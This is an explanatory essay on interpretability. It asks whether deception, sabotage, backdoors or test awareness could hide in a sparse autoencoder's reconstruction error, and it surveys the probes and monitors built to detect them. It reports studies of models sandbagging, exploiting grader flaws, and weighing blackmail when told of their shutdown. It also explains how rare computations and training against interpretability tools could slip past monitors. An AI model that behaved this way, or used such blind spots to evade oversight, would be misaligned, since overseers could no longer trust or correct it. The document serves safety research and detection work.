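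Large weights can be useless or harmful, and some small ones are important. The researchers scored each link by how much it changes the model's predictions. Removing the lowest-scoring 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. No natural cut-off separated the links that matter from those that don't, so the size of the remainder depends on where one chooses to stop. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, and the rewritten one has about 331 million links. Removing 85% of them leaves about 50 million to interpret, or 17 for every parameter in the original.

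## Could computation that matters for safety sit in the unexplained part?

Researchers who drop a model's weakest neurons or lowest-scoring weights assume that those parts do nothing important. That assumption is reasonable when explaining how a model makes a verb agree with its subject. It is less reasonable when deciding whether a model ever deceives its users or sabotages its work, because a few instances could do serious harm even if the explanation fits the rest of the model's behavior.

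Suppose a model can tell when people are testing it. The worry that this ability "sits in the reconstruction error" could mean any of three things:

- The error contains information about whether a test is going on.
- The model uses that information, for instance to behave better during tests.
- Training has pushed the information out of the features and into the error.

A probe can show that the unexplained part contains the information, but to show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. The AI Safety Camp team did this by moving the error from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject. To show that training pushed the information into the unexplained part, researchers would have to compare the model before and after that training.

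### From "optimised" to "dangerous"

The essay *Lurking in the Noise* uses a story to argue that the unexplained error is worth worrying about. A biologist wants to sterilise equipment that carries a deadly bacterium. In the biologist's model, DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. The model explains about 90% of the variance in how much protein each RNA molecule yields, and the biologist treats the other 10% as noise. None of the bacterium's proteins senses heat or works above 40 °C, so the biologist heats everything to 40 °C. The bacterium survives and kills the biologist. The heat had undone a fold in one of its RNA molecules, which triggered the production of protective proteins. RNA folding was also the source of the unexplained 10%.

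Noise is a property of the biologist's description of the bacterium, not of the bacterium itself. The same is true of reconstruction error, since a network's activations contain no randomness that could make up the error.

The essay adds that training shapes every part of a network, just as evolution shaped every part of the bacterium, including the parts that the biologist's model left out. A network that packs eight features into three dimensions can't keep them from interfering with one another, and in a sparse description this interference looks like noise. But there are many ways to pack the features (2,520 for one symmetrical arrangement, by the essay's count), and training will favour one whose interference is useful. The essay concludes that every part of a sufficiently smart model "is optimized to kill you", including the interference that looks like noise.

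The point about noise is sound, but optimisation makes a part dangerous only if something dangerous helps with the training objective, or with a goal the model has picked up along the way. One reader objected that pathogens aren't really optimised to kill people, because they need to exploit their hosts to spread, and a reply conceded this. Training likewise selects for accurate predictions and, later, for responses that score well. It shaped the dense features that track a model's place in a sentence as much as it shaped anything else in the network, and those features are harmless.

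Training changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the score, so weak side effects can survive. The tiny language model's useless link from "IN" to "utions" is one example.

Calling the unexplained part noise is not evidence that it is harmless, but the essay gives no reason to expect dangerous computation to be concentrated there. The biologist could also have heated a sample and checked whether anything survived. The equivalent check is less reassuring for a language model that recognises tests.

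### A computation that runs once in a million tokens

An explanation's average fit can't show what a model does in rare cases. In the same way, measurements of the RNA at ordinary temperatures couldn't show what its fold would do in the heat, because the fold mattered only above 40 °C.

FVU averages over tokens. If an SAE misses something that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and $r$ is its squared length there divided by the variance of the activations, the omission adds

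$$\Delta\text{FVU} = p \times r$$

Suppose a computation runs on one token in a million and is as large as the whole activation when it runs, but the sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses it entirely. If it is at right angles to the rest of the error, it raises the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) from 0.22 to 0.220001.

If a computation happens once in a million tokens and missing it raises the average squared error by 0.000001, the increase would be too small to notice. If the squared error typically varies by 0.1 from token to token, an average over a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0001, which is a hundred times larger than the increase. The sample might also not contain the computation at all. Engels and colleagues worked with about 247,000 activations, and a sample of that size has a 78% chance of including no instance of it.

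Average changes in behaviour can also hide a rare computation. Suppose the computation runs on one token in a million, and deleting the error changes the model's prediction on that token drastically, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. The average KL divergence then rises by only 0.00001 nats, whereas the SAEs that Delisle and Tan inserted raised the loss by between 0.08 and 0.24 nats. Yet a model that wrote a billion tokens a day would run the computation about a thousand times a day.

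The same weighting governs how the SAE learns. Compare the rare computation with more ordinary patterns:

| Share of tokens | Length relative to the activation | Added to FVU if missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/10 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1/10 | 0.00000001 |

Learning a faint pattern that appears once in a thousand tokens reduces the training loss ten times as much as learning the rare computation, even though the pattern's vector is only a tenth as long. An SAE with room for one more feature will therefore learn the faint pattern. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes this happening with specialised subjects. An SAE trained on general text learns the concepts that are common in that text and can miss those that matter in a narrower domain.

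A researcher could look at the worst-reconstructed tokens instead of the average. On the token where it occurs, the rare computation leaves an error as large as the activation, which would stand out. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) describes an alarm based partly on this idea. Its "energy score" adds the size of the reconstruction error to a measure of how many unusual features are active. In a small model trained only on clean children's stories, putting typos into half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text.

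They also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 out of 100 suspicious features, compared with 5.3 for failed ones. The researchers had picked those features for their correlation with success, and this evidence comes from the features, not the error. A large error can show that an input is unusual, but a typo and an attack may produce equally large errors. The check also works only on text that someone runs through it, and if a secret phrase triggers the computation, that phrase probably won't be in the sample.

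### What SAEs lose about harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs keep the information needed to recognise harmful requests. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the harmful text contained. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and alterations that were not in the training data.

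They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. The approximate results were:

| What the probe reads | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| SAE reconstruction | 0.998 | 0.951 |
| SAE reconstruction, after further training on chats | 0.998 | 0.960 |

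On the new prompts, the probe on the full activation put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, compared with about one in twenty for the probe on the reconstruction.

Probes that used only a few features did worse still. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it transferred distinctly less well to the new prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few readable features should pick up fewer accidental patterns. The SAE did help them find such patterns in their data. One of the features that best separated harmless from harmful prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts contained questions.

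They took the lower scores for reconstructions as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information. This is probably right, but there is another possible explanation. On familiar prompts, the probe did almost as well with reconstructions as with the original activations. It may have learned a direction that stopped working on new prompts, even though another direction in the same reconstructions would have kept working. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the new prompts would help show which explanation is right.

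This distinction matters in practice because a probe on full activations can miss information that is present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Its AUROC was 0.606. A probe trained on sandbagging examples reached 0.869, even though it could read only the 100 directions with the highest variance in the role-play data. The information was therefore available to the first probe, which had picked the wrong direction.

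When they chose about 14 of those 100 directions for how well they transferred, the role-play probe's score on sandbagging rose to 0.832. This is a best case, because they used labelled sandbagging examples to choose the directions. Choosing the same number by variance worked far worse. In their experiments, the variance a direction explained did not predict how useful it was for detecting deception, so an SAE could reconstruct nearly all the variance, and so have a low FVU, but still lose the directions that a monitor needs.

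Other comparisons between features and full activations have had mixed results. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B were generally as good as the original activations for detecting lies, or slightly worse, though they improved some scores in a setting that pressured the model to cause harm. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) found a clearer advantage for features in detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Without examples of the particular backdoor, the best single SAE feature detected triggered behaviour with an AUROC of 0.780 to 0.868 across four models, and methods based on the residual stream transferred less reliably.

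Safety-relevant information is evidently not confined to the error, but it is not always easy to use when it is in the features. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports suspicious features for hedging, refusal and programming errors in models that were sandbagging, but the researchers still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped the people trying to identify those models.

### Looking in the error itself

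All of these comparisons are indirect. No published experiment seems to have probed a language model's reconstruction error for deception, harmful intent or sabotage. The AI Safety Camp team's probes for truth and speaker came closest but gave no clear answer.

*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) measured the effect of SAE error directly in a system that detects anomalies in images, by replacing the system's activations with SAE reconstructions. Leaving out the error lowered the AUROC from 0.872 to 0.837 across 40 image categories, so the error contained information that the detector was using. It is unknown whether this carries over to a language model's more abstract concepts.

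A first test on language models would be cheap. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its score splits exactly into a part from the reconstruction and a part from the error:

$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot \hat{x} + w \cdot \varepsilon + b$$

In the first worked example, the activation was $(5, 10, 5)$ and the reconstruction was $(5, 6, 8)$. A probe that reads only the second entry scores 10, of which 6 comes from the reconstruction and 4 from the error. If the alarm goes off at 8, the reconstruction alone would not trigger it. Researchers who already have a good probe for harmful intent and an SAE for the same layer could compute both parts of the score for every prompt without training anything.

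Results from a new probe trained on the error alone are easier to misread. Suppose an SAE has a good feature for harmful intent but records its strength as 9 when it should be 10. The error then contains the missing 1, in the same direction, every time the feature is active. A probe could detect harmful intent very accurately from the error, even though the SAE had captured the concept. It is better to compare a probe trained on the reconstruction with one trained on the reconstruction and the error as separate inputs.

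Researchers could test whether the model uses any such information by taking the error from a harmful request, inserting it into a matched harmless one, and checking whether the model starts to refuse. This would repeat the grammar experiment, but look at refusal instead of the verb.

There is little reason to expect ordinary training to push a dangerous computation into the error. Researchers usually train the SAE after the model, so the model has had no chance to adapt to what the SAE misses. Even so, the SAE's own training tends to leave rare computations in the error. The danger is greater if developers train a model until an interpretability tool stops finding anything wrong, because that training rewards hiding an unwanted computation from the tool as well as removing it.

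### Reading the whole activation with a probe

One answer to this problem is to use a probe on the full activation instead of an SAE's reconstruction. This doesn't require anyone to have found the right features, and the probe's input still includes whatever the SAE would have missed.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that such probes detect sabotage, as well as deception that the model doesn't put into words. Its probes read the residual stream at six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. The simplest kind is a separate linear classifier for each layer, and another kind replaces each classifier with a small network of 256 hidden units. The language model itself stays unchanged.

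Information about deception also seems to be spread across many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for deception, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this on what was left. They found about 20 directions that encoded deception in a model with 3 billion parameters, and nearly 100 in two larger ones. An SAE that missed a few of those directions might well keep others. Deleting one "deception feature" would probably leave most of the information in place.

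Deception takes different forms, which makes it hard to detect with a single probe. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes flagged honest answers as deceptive and responded to spurious patterns, even in simple cases. Their best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight would have improved it by 0.108. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which threats they care about and use a probe to match.

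The method is limited because a probe can detect only what somebody thought to look for, and it needs labelled examples. Nobody has those examples for the one-in-a-million computation. Using a probe is also more like predicting a disease from a symptom than fitting a structural equation. It can show that a model is probably lying, but not what led to the lie or which parts of the activation the later layers use. In the path-model sense, nearly the whole activation remains unexplained, although the monitor may work well.

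### Explaining only what fine-tuning changed

Another approach is to explain only what changed during fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing model, for instance so that it reasons at length before answering. This smaller task may be enough if a worrying behaviour appeared during fine-tuning.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, do this by keeping the original MLP layer and training a sparse transcoder, $T$, to supply only the difference:

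$$\text{MLP}_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{original}}(x) + T(x)$$

They compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with a reasoning model built from it. Their adapters needed an average of between 0.1 and 10 active features, where ordinary transcoders need 20 to 200. The table shows how often each version's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Version | Disagreement |
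|---|---|
| Original model | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with the original MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus an adapter with 0.1 active features | 13.6% |
| The same, plus an adapter with 10 active features | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs fully retrained instead | 8.5% |

The last row shows roughly the best result possible with this training data, which came from a different reasoning model. The adapter therefore accounts for very little of the remaining disagreement.

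Reasoning models often break off their reasoning with words like "Wait". Hu and colleagues also used the adapters to trace this behavior to about 5,600 features, or 2.5% of the total. Removing these features from the adapter more than halved the length of responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

But the original MLP runs alongside the adapter, with no labels. It plays the same role as a linear bypass, except that it is nonlinear and does most of the layer's computation. The method also copies over the fine-tuned attention layers without explaining them. Even the "Wait" habit, which fine-tuning brought out, depended largely on computation in the original model. A dangerous behaviour could work the same way, with a few new features activating computation that was already there. If the original model already had the behaviour and fine-tuning left it alone, we should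 not expect the adapter to contain it.

Hu and colleagues also warn that an adapter feature may not represent a new computation, because the fine-tuned layer may do what it did before but write the result in a slightly different direction. About 48% of the features looked like those of any language model, and only about 9% seemed directly related to reasoning.

### Describing activations in words

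A sentence can express a concept that is missing from an SAE's fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces those features with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the pair for a close reconstruction.

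The researchers used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It decided against blackmail and, in the example shown, wrote nothing about a test, but the NLA's text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

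To check this more widely, they sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if the text for any of those tokens mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten, no response expressed suspicion. Two of 50 transcripts of real coding work also counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the method detects real suspicion.

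There is also some evidence that the model uses what the NLA describes. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. It nearly always gave an even one. They then edited the NLA's text to say that the model would be penalised for even numbers and converted the edit into a change in the activation. After this change, the model gave odd numbers much more often. However, the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour did not appear with the public version of the model.

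None of this places evaluation awareness in an SAE's reconstruction error. "Unspoken" means that the model didn't write it down, not that the SAE had no feature for it, and the researchers generally found strong agreement between NLA texts and SAE features. A separate experiment comes closer. An AI agent had to work out why a model behaved oddly, when the model's trainers had taught it to exploit known flaws in the system that graded its answers. With an NLA, the agent could find the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. An SAE trained on general text had features for individual quirks, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the grader that connected them. Here a safety-relevant concept was missing from the features and another method could recover it. (The NLA may have had help, since it started as a copy of the model in question and so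 began with some of the same knowledge.)

NLAs also leave a large residual. They explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations (an FVU of 0.2 to 0.4). Fit is again a poor guide to how useful the text is. The NLA for Opus 4.6 fit worse than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of how informative its texts were, although the models differ too much for a strict comparison.

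The texts also contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean royal records, an NLA might name a book that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more when it recurs at several tokens. They can check claims about the passage by comparing them with it, but they can't check claims about what the model was thinking that way. They also say the model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

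Rare events remain a practical problem. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running it on more than about ten thousand tokens is impractical. A sample of that size has a 1% chance of including an event that occurs once in a million tokens. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because a sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand usually missed the passage where the model expressed it.

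### Running only the part that people understand

All of these methods need someone to find the dangerous computation. A reader of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, an essay on how much of a model one must understand to rule out deception, suggested that researchers who understand 99.9% of a model could avoid this search by running only that part, leaving out the rest and any deception in it. Years earlier, someone discussing *Zoom In*, an early article on circuits, had similarly proposed understanding the algorithms in 95% of a network and then rewriting them as a transparent program.

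If the one-in-a-million computation really is in the error, deleting the error would remove that computation even if nobody knew it existed. Any linear bypass would also have to be deleted, because it can carry information that nobody has labelled.

Current explanations are far too incomplete to rule out safety-relevant computation in the unexplained part. According to one reply, they explain about 20% to 50% of the small parts of models that they try to cover. Inserting a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute, and a fully explained model would need a replacement at every layer.

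Another reply questioned what "understand" means here. A reconstruction depends on the exact strength of each feature, while a label such as "legal text" describes only roughly when the feature is active. If later layers respond differently to strengths of 7.1 and 7.3, the feature can carry extra information that its label doesn't describe, even if the reconstruction has no error.

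## What should a mechanistic claim report about its residual?

Every current explanation of a large model leaves something out, so readers need to know how much is missing and whether it could make the explanation's claims false. Interpretability papers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), and many also report the rise in loss. Social scientists report much more about what their models miss, although some of their figures have proved easy to abuse.

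### Fit indices

The most familiar figure is $R^2$, the share of variance explained (1 minus the FVU), which covers one equation at a time. To judge a whole path diagram, researchers compare the correlations it implies with those in their data. They call the differences residual correlations, or residual covariances if the variables keep their original units.

The diagram in which exercise improves sleep and sleep improves mood, with correlations of 0.6 and 0.5, implies a correlation of 0.3 between exercise and mood. If the correlation in a survey of 501 people is 0.4 instead, that pair has a residual correlation of 0.1, and the other two pairs have none.

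The standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) is a kind of average of these differences:

$$\text{SRMR} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \le j} (r_{ij} - \hat{r}_{ij})^2}$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is a correlation in the data, $\hat{r}_{ij}$ is the one the diagram implies, and $k$ is the number of entries, counting each variable's correlation with itself. Three variables give six entries, so the SRMR is $\sqrt{0.01/6} \approx 0.04$.

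The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the number of ways in which the diagram could have failed:

$$\text{RMSEA} = \sqrt{\frac{\max(\chi^2 - df,\; 0)}{df\,(N - 1)}}$$

$N$ is the sample size, and $\chi^2$ is a test statistic that grows with both the misfit and $N$. The degrees of freedom, $df$, are the number of correlations minus the number of coefficients, which is 3 − 2 = 1. In this survey $\chi^2$ is about 10.5, so the RMSEA is about 0.14.

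By a common rule of thumb, a good model has an SRMR below 0.08 and an RMSEA below 0.06. The exercise diagram easily meets the SRMR threshold because that index averages the single mismatch over six entries, five of which the diagram reproduces exactly. It far exceeds the RMSEA threshold because that index divides by a single degree of freedom. Readers also need the residual correlations, since neither index shows that the mismatch is between exercise and mood.

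### Repairing the fit afterwards

Software for structural equation models can list how much the fit would improve with each arrow or arc that the researcher left out. Adding an arc between exercise and the error term for mood makes the fit perfect. So does adding a direct arrow from exercise to mood. The two repairs are equivalent models, but they disagree about what exercise does:

| Diagram | Residual correlation | Effect on mood of one more unit of exercise |
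|---|---|---|
| Exercise → sleep → mood | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus an arc | 0 | 0.24 |
| The same, plus a direct arrow | 0 | 0.40 |

Some arcs are well justified. Two survey questions with nearly the same wording will probably share some measurement error, and a researcher can say so before seeing the data. Researchers misuse arcs when they add whichever one most improves the fit, don't name the omitted cause it stands for, and then report the fit as if the arc had been in the diagram from the start. If none of 20 possible arcs is real and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

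An attribution graph also fits perfectly because it adds in the recorded reconstruction errors, but it shows them openly as nodes. Interpretability researchers come closer to the social scientists' abuse when they change thresholds and regroup features until a diagram looks clean, then publish only that diagram.

Freedman thought that no fit statistic could fix this. He argued that a path model starts from assumptions about which variables matter and how the errors behave, and that calculations on the same data can't supply the evidence for those assumptions, so researchers have to go and check them. He admired John Snow, who studied cholera in London in the 1850s, when two companies supplied water to houses in the same streets. One company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage and the other had not. Snow went door to door to find out which company served the houses where people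 had died. He counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses for the company with the dirty intake, and 37 for the other. Snow didn't need a regression, because he had found neighbours who differed in little except their water.

Interpretability researchers can do this kind of checking much more cheaply than Snow could, by changing one feature and running the model again.

### How strong would an omitted cause have to be?

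Researchers who can't measure an omitted cause can still calculate how strong it would have to be to overturn their result. This is called sensitivity analysis, and *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* (2023) traces it back at least to a 1959 study of smoking and lung cancer by Cornfield and colleagues. If smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers, and a hidden trait accounts for all of the difference, that trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible trait that was.

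Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a version for regression. It describes the omitted cause by two shares. $R^2_D$ is the share of the variation in the included cause that the omitted one explains, after allowing for the control variables. $R^2_Y$ is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains. The resulting bias has the size

$$|\text{bias}| = se \times \sqrt{df} \times \sqrt{\frac{R^2_Y\,R^2_D}{1 - R^2_D}}$$

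where $se$ is the standard error of the estimate and $df$ is now the degrees of freedom of the regression. The robustness value (RV) is how large the two shares have to be, if they are equal, for the bias to match the whole estimate:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

with $t$ for the estimate divided by its standard error.

In Freedman's schooling example, each year of school raised the logarithm of income by 0.05. Suppose the standard error was 0.01 and there were 400 degrees of freedom. Then $t = 5$, $f = 5/20 = 0.25$, and

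$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{0.0039 + 0.25} - 0.0625\right) \approx 0.22$$

An omitted cause such as family background could account for the entire estimated effect of schooling if it explained 22% of the remaining variation in both schooling and income. A cause that explained only 10% of the remaining variation in schooling could do the same if it explained 60% of that in income, so the robustness value of 22% is a summary, not a minimum for each share.

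Whether 22% is a lot depends on the subject, but researchers can compare it with the share explained by a variable they measured. If parents' education explains 4% of the variation in schooling and 3% in income, an omitted cause would have to be several times as important as parents' education to reach 22%. *Formal Covariate Benchmarking to Bound Omitted Variable Bias* argues that ruling out such strong causes makes the case for a result much stronger. Ruling them out still takes knowledge of the subject, so Freedman's objection still applies.

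The robustness value is especially useful for large samples. With 10,000 degrees of freedom instead of 400, a result with the same $t$ of 5 has a robustness value of only 4.9%. Interpretability researchers often have millions of tokens, so they can easily find a highly significant link that a weak omitted cause would explain away. *Sensemakr* (Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, 2024) describes software that computes the robustness value for routine reporting.

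### From a regression to a network

No published work seems to have applied the robustness value to reconstruction error, and several things would have to change first.

Cinelli and Hazlett designed the bias formula for an unmeasured cause, but a researcher can compute the reconstruction error and add it to the regression. However, the error is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, and a regression with that many predictors can fit almost anything, so the researcher would have to measure both shares on new text. The error and the features are also functions of the same activation, so the error may predict a feature's strength very closely. If $R^2_D$ is 0.99, the last factor in the formula can be as large as 10, and the formula rules out hardly anything.

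Interventions remove much of the need for the regression. When a researcher suppresses a feature in the original model, the error at that layer stays the same, so it can't bias the measured effect of suppressing the feature. But the error may also affect the output. A more useful counterpart to the robustness value would therefore be a ratio of effects on the output. It would divide the smallest effect of the error that would make the claim fail by the largest effect the researcher has measured. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the claim fails only if the error has a much larger effect than any the researcher has measured.

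The robustness value is also based on averages over a population, but a safety claim may fail because of one prompt in a million. The largest measured effect is a better guide than the average, though only for the prompts in the sample.

In one case the researcher can set a limit without any sampling. If the error reaches an output directly, its contribution is a dot product, and this can't exceed the product of the two lengths:

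$$|g \cdot \varepsilon| \le \|g\|\,\|\varepsilon\|$$

The error in the first worked example, $(0, 4, -3)$, has length 5. If the output reads along $g = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$, which has length 0.62, the contribution can't be more than 3.1 in either direction. The actual contribution is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1. If overturning a claim would take a contribution above 4, no error of this length could do it through this direct path. The limit is very loose for real activations: with 3,584 entries, it is about 60 times the typical contribution of a randomly oriented error. The limit also doesn't cover the paths through later layers, which can amplify the error.

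### Claims of contribution and claims of absence

As with the Michael Jordan circuit, how much a residual matters depends on whether a paper claims that something contributes to a behaviour or that nothing else does.

Suppose a language model reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "decline". Its margin is the score for "approve" minus the score for "decline". A researcher trains an SAE on one layer and finds features for the applicant's income. For one applicant, the margin is 4, and suppressing the income features in the original model reduces it to 1.

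The researcher can now claim that the income features contribute 3 to this applicant's margin. The reconstruction error was present in both runs, so the result holds whether the SAE has an FVU of 0.02 or 0.6. Even if the error turned out to carry the applicant's postcode, the income features would still have had the measured effect.

Suppose the researcher claims that the model decides on income and debt *alone*. If the error encodes the postcode, and the postcode can move the margin by 5, the claim is false, and the model would turn down some people because of where they live. A low FVU doesn't rule this out, and neither does the effect of the income features. To support the claim, the researcher needs to report a bound on how far the error can move the margin.

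To estimate one, the researcher can swap one applicant's error for that of another with the same income and debt, as the AI Safety Camp team did with sentences. This tests everything else that differs between the two errors, including things nobody has thought of. If no swap moves the margin by more than 0.3, the researcher has some evidence that the error doesn't change decisions with a margin above 0.3. (The features for things other than income and debt need the same test, but the researcher can at least see those.)

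The number of swaps limits the strength of the claim. If none of $n$ swaps changes a decision, the true rate of changes could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For 400 swaps, that is 0.75%. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about 3 million swaps with no changes.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues make a related distinction between the effect of changing a component and the location of a mechanism. Once the researcher has fixed the model and the intervention, the question about the effect has one right answer. The question about location may not, because networks often contain several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. If pathways A and B are each enough, a circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit containing only B. Removing just one of them from the model changes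 nothing, because the other takes over. Finding that suppressing a feature has no effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

### Circuits as estimates

Even a well-tested circuit depends on which prompts the researcher used. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measures how much it varies. The experiments use GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three standard tasks: subject-verb agreement, naming the person who receives something in a short story, and giving a year later than the one in the prompt.

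In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of each connection varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation that was typically about half the mean. With a faster estimate based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

This variation can change the diagram because a circuit either includes a connection or leaves it out. Suppose a connection's effect has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 1.05 across prompts, and the threshold for inclusion is 1. An average over 100 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1, so the connection will drop out of the circuit about a third of the time, even though the model hasn't changed.

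To see how much whole circuits vary, they drew 100 new samples from the same prompts, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Statisticians call this bootstrapping. They compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and paraphrases. Averaged over models and tasks, the results were:

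| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more stable than its individual connections, which would explain the better figures for new prompts. This may not be the reason, since a new set of prompts is also a new sample. The 15% figure for paraphrases excludes the agreement task. On that task, the outputs of the circuits they list for one of the Llama models differed from the model's about three quarters of the time.

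The choice of method mattered even more. On the year task, two settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 connections for the same Llama model, with only three connections in common (a Jaccard index of 0.09). Yet one circuit's output differed from the model's on 19% of prompts and the other's on 20%, so reporting only the size of the mismatch would not distinguish the two explanations.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the mean Jaccard index over at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The index counts every connection equally, so a circuit could score badly because its unimportant connections varied, even if its core stayed the same. They also tested only one family of search methods.

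A stable result can still be an artefact of the method. "Dead Salmons" therefore proposes running the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ is the number of copies, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well as the real network}}{B + 1}$$

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, an older language model, with probes on 20 randomised copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than probes on the copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only in the middle layers. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so the real network has to beat every copy to pass at the 5% level. More copies would have made the failures more convincing.

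The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can go wrong. The estimate can be noisy. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind can fit badly. Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Or the researcher can measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example by showing that a probe can read a concept and concluding that the network computes it. FVU, SRMR and RMSEA detect only a bad fit. The paper proposes stating exactly what question the explanation is meant to answer, reporting the remaining error and its uncertainty, and testing the result against randomised networks.

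### A short reporting list

These practices suggest seven things a paper could report about its residual. The table applies them to the loan circuit, with invented results on 400 applications that the researcher did not use to build the circuit.

| What to report | The loan circuit |
|---|---|
| The claim, and the prompts it covers | Income features raise the approval margin, on consumer loan applications in English |
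| Size of the error on those prompts, and anything unlabelled that it doesn't count | FVU of 0.22 with 60 active features; no linear bypass, no frozen attention |
| Effect of the error on the behaviour | Swapping errors between applicants with the same income and debt moves the margin by 0.4 on average and 2.1 at most; 31 of 400 decisions change |
| Effect that would overturn the claim | For "income matters more than anything in the error": 3.0, or 1.4 times the largest measured effect |
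| Stability | Mean Jaccard index of 0.72 over 100 bootstrap samples; income features appear in all 100 circuits, features for time in current job in 58 |
| Randomised networks | The circuit recovers 81% of the margin; the best of 99 randomised networks gives 35% (p = 0.01) |
| Changes made after seeing results | The researcher added the job features after drawing a first diagram |

The claim should come first because the figures mean little without it. An error consistent with "income contributes" can refute "only income and debt contribute".

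The researcher should measure the error on loan applications rather than general text, because an SAE can fit one subject much worse than another. The same row should list any linear bypass or frozen attention patterns, since these aren't included in the error. For an attribution graph, the row should also give the replacement and completeness scores.

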